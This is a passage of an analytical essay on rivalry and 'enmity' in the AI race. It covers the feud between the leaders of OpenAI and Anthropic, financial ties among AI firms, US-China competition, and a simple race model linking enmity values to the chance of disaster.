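Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Much of what outsiders know about his break with Altman comes from Keach Hagey's article in *The Wall Street Journal*, which To Vima republished, and from Kevin Roose's September 2026 article in *The Atlantic*. Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book and obtained internal emails and chat logs. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, summarises Roose's article in detail.

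An early dispute at OpenAI bears on enmity between states as well as between people. In 2017 the company needed money, and Brockman and Sutskever considered a "Countries Plan", under which governments would bid for rights to its future AGI. They reasoned that governments would eventually seize such a powerful technology anyway. In an email that December, Amodei objected that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

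OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The two versions may partly describe different stages of the idea. 凤凰网's summary, *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), says it began as an alliance of countries that would share the benefits and only later became a competition for early access. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, *The New Yorker* reviewed documents from the time and concluded that the plan was real and popular with executives.

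Other documents record a quarrel over status. When Altman promoted Amodei in November 2019, he emailed the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects that others wanted to pursue. Before leaving in late 2020, Amodei wrote a long memo contrasting "market" companies such as OpenAI with "public-good" companies that would study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

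The two sides then negotiated what they called "the divorce". Amodei's group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks and take some research documents, after which neither side would poach from the other for a year. Both promised not to disparage each other. Evidently, people who loathe each other can still make a deal when a court can enforce it, but court enforcement is harder to arrange for a secret AI project.

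### What people remember

Accounts of private conversations are less certain. Hagey reports that Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said another executive had told him so. When that executive came in and knew nothing about it, Altman denied having said this, and the siblings began shouting. Altman told *The New Yorker* that this wasn't quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

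Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge, but he also told those two that he would resign if they both asked him to. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes *The New Yorker* as reporting that all three confirmed the pact. Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic" on Altman's part, while Amodei saw it as conflicting with the promise he had received.

Amodei also believed that Altman had misled him about Microsoft. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. A company that meant to keep this promise would have very low enmity towards the safer project. An acquisition of OpenAI was the most likely way to carry out the clause, so Amodei wanted Microsoft to have no veto over one. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei suspected that Altman had conceded the point to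 get the deal with Microsoft done, or had never raised it.

These stories probably deserve some caution even when several people tell them, because former colleagues who now own shares in competing companies have had years to decide who was to blame. Hagey found that the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI over power and credit as well as safety.

People close to the Amodeis told Roose that the siblings still despise Altman and Brockman. Amodei called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in an internal chat. OpenAI employees described the siblings as power-hungry hypocrites who warned about AI while speeding up the race.

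### Separating dislike from distrust

These insults express several beliefs, only some of which concern enmity. In late February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which had just fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models. In a leaked memo reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater". The table gives the most natural reading of several complaints.

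| Complaint | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Altman makes promises that conflict | Trust, because he might break an agreement |
| OpenAI's messaging is "safety theater" | Doubt about the rival's safety |
| Altman and OpenAI are "evil" | Enmity, because even a safe victory would give them power |
| The Amodeis are power-hungry | Enmity, for the same reason |
| The Amodeis warn of danger while speeding up the race | Doubt about the rival's safety, or trust |

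As in the standard gamble, doubts about safety can be mistaken for enmity. An executive with an enmity of 0.2 towards each of two competitors would accept a 28% risk of disaster to beat the one she thinks has a 90% chance of building a safe system, and a 52% risk to beat the one she thinks has a 60% chance. An observer who knew that she despised the second company's boss might attribute the whole difference to the feud.

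Roose's portrait of Amodei does not resolve this problem. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Roose's book and interviews. In that summary, Amodei compares himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged America to build the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany could. VandeHei describes Amodei as someone who must "get there before the reckless do", but can't tell whether the reckless are China or Altman. Fear that a rival is reckless is doubt that it will act safely, which is different from enmity.

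### Does the hostility change what companies do?

The release of ChatGPT is the best available case. Reuters reported in June 2026 (carried by Daily Sabah) that Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022 and ordered staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. They released ChatGPT about two weeks later. OpenAI officials had earlier considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, so the rumours may have brought the launch forward by about four months. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back to do safety research.

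This is good evidence that rivalry made OpenAI hurry, but much weaker evidence that dislike of Amodei did, because any company would like to launch a new kind of product first. To separate the two motives, an analyst would need to know whether Altman would have reacted as strongly to the same rumour about another developer.

The later race to go public has a similar problem. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman said publicly that he didn't want to rush, but three people told Reuters that he had clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready in time. The first company to list could influence how investors judge the other. Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue, including money it later passes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after paying Microsoft.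 OpenAI told its staff that Anthropic's figures were inflated, and Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice.

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November and ending the day worth about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. With that much money at stake, its executives had good reason to want to beat OpenAI even if they had liked its leaders.

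Public insults can be commercially useful too. Anthropic presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to competitors that Amodei has likened to tobacco companies. Its Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026 mocked putting adverts in chatbots, which OpenAI planned to do. Altman called the advertisements deceptive. Fortune (2026) described the exchange as a change of tone, because OpenAI had previously avoided naming Anthropic and Anthropic had mostly talked about its own principles. An index based on public insults would have jumped that month, although the private hostility was already more than five years old.

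The tone of these feuds also exaggerates how far apart the companies are. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to be confrontational, even when the two are fairly close intellectually or commercially.

AI companies have cooperated while their leaders were feuding. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in September 2026 Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Altman did so seven months after he and Amodei had refused to hold hands in a group photograph at a summit in New Delhi. These steps show that the leaders' dislike isn't strong enough to prevent cooperation that suits both companies, but they required little sacrifice, so they don't show that the dislike is harmless.

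### What animosity can measure

Personal animosity is a poor measure of the level of enmity, e. It can leave out most of what a company loses when a rival wins, such as revenue and investors' confidence, and it includes distrust and doubts about safety that don't belong in e. Boards, large investors and finance chiefs also limit how far a leader can act on his animosity, and they may care very little about a ten-year-old quarrel.

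Animosity may be more useful for comparing pairs of competitors, which the simplest race model treats as identical. If Anthropic would take a greater risk to stop OpenAI than to stop Google DeepMind, the difference might reflect the feud, especially since Amodei once considered moving to DeepMind. But Google distributes Anthropic's models and shares in the revenue, so Anthropic also has a financial reason to mind a Google victory less. Asking Anthropic's leaders how much they would mind a safe win by each competitor would isolate the feud only if they assumed that Anthropic's income would be the same whichever one won.

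The other test, a change of leader, came briefly during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023. After firing Altman, the board spoke to Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. A former executive testified that the directors considered this "extremely briefly", and news of it infuriated many OpenAI employees. Altman returned within days, too soon to show whether Anthropic would have competed less fiercely with OpenAI without him.

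## Whether firms and states differ in enmity

Enmity should be higher between the American and Chinese governments than between American AI developers. OpenAI's directors could at least consider merging with Anthropic after firing Altman, but the United States and China can't merge. A country that comes second in an AI race also seems to have more to lose than a company does. There is fairly good evidence for this prediction where the loss is money, but very little where it is power.

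| | American AI companies | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| What the loser loses | Revenue, investors' money and influence over the technology | Military security and political independence, as well as markets |
| Whether the winner can compensate the loser | Yes, with shares, licences or cash | Partly, with shared technology, but hardly for lost security |
| Who can enforce a promise | Courts and regulators | Nobody above the two governments |
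| Ties between the rivals | Shareholdings, cloud contracts and a common pool of staff | Trade in goods and minerals, and Chinese models that anyone can download |

Enforcement mainly affects trust, and lowers enmity only when it makes compensation believable.

### Competitors that own and supply each other

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both companies sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Microsoft, which also backs OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia bought shares in a $26 billion private sale at the IPO price.

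Under the profit-weight formula, a stake like Google's lowers enmity modestly. If missing the winner's profit were as bad as a disaster, receiving 13.4% of Anthropic's winnings would lower Google's enmity towards Anthropic from 1 to about 0.87. The stake wouldn't lower Anthropic's enmity towards Google, since Anthropic doesn't share in Google's profits.

Google also earns money from Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. But in its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies it depends on may put their own computing needs first and learn things that help them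 compete.

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, is a more surprising supplier. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) put the rent for that data centre at $1.25 billion a month. By October the two companies had agreed terms worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

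SpaceX rents Anthropic a large amount of computing power at an ordinary price, which it probably would not do if it dreaded Anthropic's victory. Three things weaken this inference. SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, so it gave up less than one would infer from the rent. The contracts are short, and either side can give notice from early 2027. Helping Anthropic also hurts OpenAI, and Musk may see that as a benefit.

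Staff also link rival companies by moving between them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A researcher whose employer loses the race can often get a job with the winner, so she has less to lose than a founder, who would lose control of the company. These moves can also start quarrels, such as the feud between Altman and Amodei and xAI's trade-secret suit.

### Losses that shares don't cover

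Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. If Anthropic won the race, Google would get money but no say over how Anthropic used a very powerful system.

That matters because some leaders fear a rival's power more than its profits, as the feuds over OpenAI showed. A 13% dividend would do little to reassure someone who thinks a competitor is evil.

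A decisive lead could also make the dividend impossible to collect. In his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. If a company gained that kind of power, its shareholders couldn't count on a court to make it pay. Bova and colleagues accept that their windfall clause has this weakness. Enmity between two American companies could then be nearly as high as between two countries, unless the US government kept control of the winner.

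Such a lead may never happen. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect spies to make any advantage short-lived, and others who think AGI could help states make binding commitments. Either would give states less reason to fear coming second.

Even in an ordinary market, losing would hurt some AI companies much more than others. Google would still have its search engine, while Anthropic has no comparable older business and owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company to be claiming in its share filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to automate AI research. Anthropic's enmity towards Google could therefore be higher than Google's towards Anthropic for purely commercial reasons.

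### An authoritarian victory and American containment

The heads of American AI companies have made the case for high enmity between states in unusual detail. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, a limit that powerful AI may remove. Anthropic also expects a lead in AI to bring a military lead, since a government could put a new capability into use within weeks, and calls the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition".

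Those arguments are about enmity, because the harm would occur even if China's systems worked as intended. The paper's complaints about Chinese safety practices instead reflect doubt about the rival's safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common jailbreak on a DeepSeek model, it complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

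Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the tighter chip controls it recommends, since they would weaken developers that sell cheaper models. But ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, which presumably loses them customers. That suggests some sincerity, although a company that only feared copying might do the same.

The Chinese argument is that America wants to contain China. Global Times claimed that Amodei's September essay was full of "containment provisions", and most respondents in the Tsinghua poll believed that containment was American policy. *2028* gives some grounds for this belief. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and considers a lead necessary for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. A Chinese official who believed this plan would work could dread an American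 victory for that reason alone, even if the victory were perfectly safe.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that the grave danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. The same question applies to Chinese fears of an American lead. Anthropic itself says that the competition has no finish line. If so, a country that falls behind has a chance to recover, so it loses less than the word "victory" implies.

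### Chinese models in American products

The two governments also behave less like mortal enemies than these arguments imply. They have kept talking through rounds of chip controls, and many American companies now build on Chinese AI.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees complained about this in a report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, because the models are cheap, flexible and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb uses them to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer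 2 model on a Chinese model from Moonshot (Nextgov, *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026).

There are many similar cases. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models (Luong 2026, in *Two Loops*). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* adds that some Western developers use Chinese models to produce training data for their own models.

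The chairs see Chinese AI models as a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar equipment. They think Beijing wants lasting dependence on Chinese models, and report that it has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. American business is less worried. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes the largest technology companies resisting broad restrictions on Chinese models in July.

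Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of free Chinese models is weak evidence of low enmity between the United States and China. Neither company is racing to build superintelligence. They have paid the Chinese developers nothing, and Airbnb runs its versions on servers in America. Even if their choices weakened the United States a little, the whole country would bear that loss while the companies kept the savings. A profit-seeking company would therefore use a good free model whatever its managers thought of a Chinese victory.

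China's decision to give models away is a little more informative, because it helps American developers too. But a government with high enmity could still allow this if it expected to gain more from foreign users than its rivals gained from the models.

### How the two rivalries affect each other

A common foreign rival can lead domestic competitors to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to stop Chinese developers copying their models. Chinese state media took this as a sign of American "anxiety" about China's progress, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

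The foreign rival also affects how far companies will slow down. Amodei once argued that democracies couldn't usefully slow down because authoritarian countries would keep going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now proposes that companies in democracies first agree on limits among themselves, with government help, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks this can preserve America's lead, partly by keeping the chip controls. Those controls make a slowdown safer for American companies, but they also give China more reason to fear an American victory.

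Others, including Trump, cite China as a reason to avoid limits. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would affect the race by only 1% or 2%.

The strength of the China argument depends heavily on that estimate. In one example, two American companies each have a 35% chance of winning and a Chinese developer has a 30% chance. Each developer's system is 85% likely to be safe. New limits would raise this to 90% for the American systems but shift some of the chance of winning to the Chinese developer. If the American companies' enmity towards each other is 0.2, they should accept the limits whenever their enmity towards the Chinese developer is below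 the figure in the table.

| Chance of winning that shifts to China | Accept the limits if enmity towards China is below |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 1.90 |
| 4 percentage points | 0.97 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.42 |

If the shift is 2 points, the limits make sense even for a company that considers a Chinese victory much worse than a disaster. If it is 10 points, a company with ordinary fears of China should refuse them. An executive who cites China as a reason to oppose a rule may therefore have high enmity, expect the rule to cause a large shift, or simply dislike regulation.

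Low enmity between companies in the same country doesn't necessarily help, either. If the two American companies' enmity towards each other were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the last figure in the table would rise from 0.42 to 0.55. Companies with less enmity towards each other lose more when a compatriot's chance of winning shifts to a foreign company.

Treating companies and states as separate players may also fit the United States better than China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which races developed between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. Races between companies alone tended to develop when governments did not constrain developers and ignored the risks. The paper notes that Chinese firms more often represent the interests of the state, so a Chinese developer's own enmity may not matter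 much.

### A model with two values of enmity

A simple extension of the original race model has two countries with two companies each, and two values of enmity *e* instead of one. A company has enmity *e_w* towards the other company in its country and *e_b* towards each of the two companies in the other country.

When no team knows any team's capability, a company that cuts corners is equally likely to take victory from any of its three rivals, so it acts on its average enmity toward them, (e_w + 2e_b)/3. Putting this average into the original formula gives a safety level of μ/(4 × average enmity). The table shows the chance of disaster when μ, the ceiling on capability, is 1.2.

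| Enmity within a country | Enmity between countries | Average | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The first two rows have the same risk, so a single e of 0.6 would have been good enough for predicting it but useless for deciding what to do. Removing all enmity between compatriots lowers the risk only from 50% to 44%, which is the most that a windfall clause within each country could achieve here. Halving the enmity between countries lowers it to 10%.

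The result changes when everyone knows who is ahead. In the original model, the leader's safety is then its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. With several rivals, the leader has to calculate this for each one and adopt the lowest result. If an American runner-up is 0.1 behind and has an enmity of 0.2, it limits the leader's safety to 0.5. If a Chinese developer is 0.2 behind and has an enmity of 0.8, it limits the leader's safety to 0.25. The Chinese developer therefore determines how dangerous the race is, even though it is in third place, and better relations between the two American companies wouldn't make the race safer.

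With these values, the Chinese developer stops affecting the leader's safety once it is more than four times as far behind as the American runner-up. If capability grew steadily and the runner-up were one month behind, a Chinese developer three months behind would still affect the leader's safety, but one six months behind would not. The House Homeland Security Committee report argues that China is no longer safely six months behind in some critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

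The values of 0.2 and 0.8 are invented, but the evidence supports using separate values for firms and states. Company filings show that American developers own stakes in each other and sell each other computing power, and courts can enforce those contracts. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and no court can force either government to keep its agreements.

The claim that e_b is larger than e_w is still an assumption. It holds only if coming second would cost a country its security and an American winner would stay subject to American law. If leads are brief, e_b could be quite low, and if the winner escapes the law, e_w could be almost as high as e_b. Even this version of the model also assumes that America's enmity towards China equals China's towards America, and there is no good reason to think it does.
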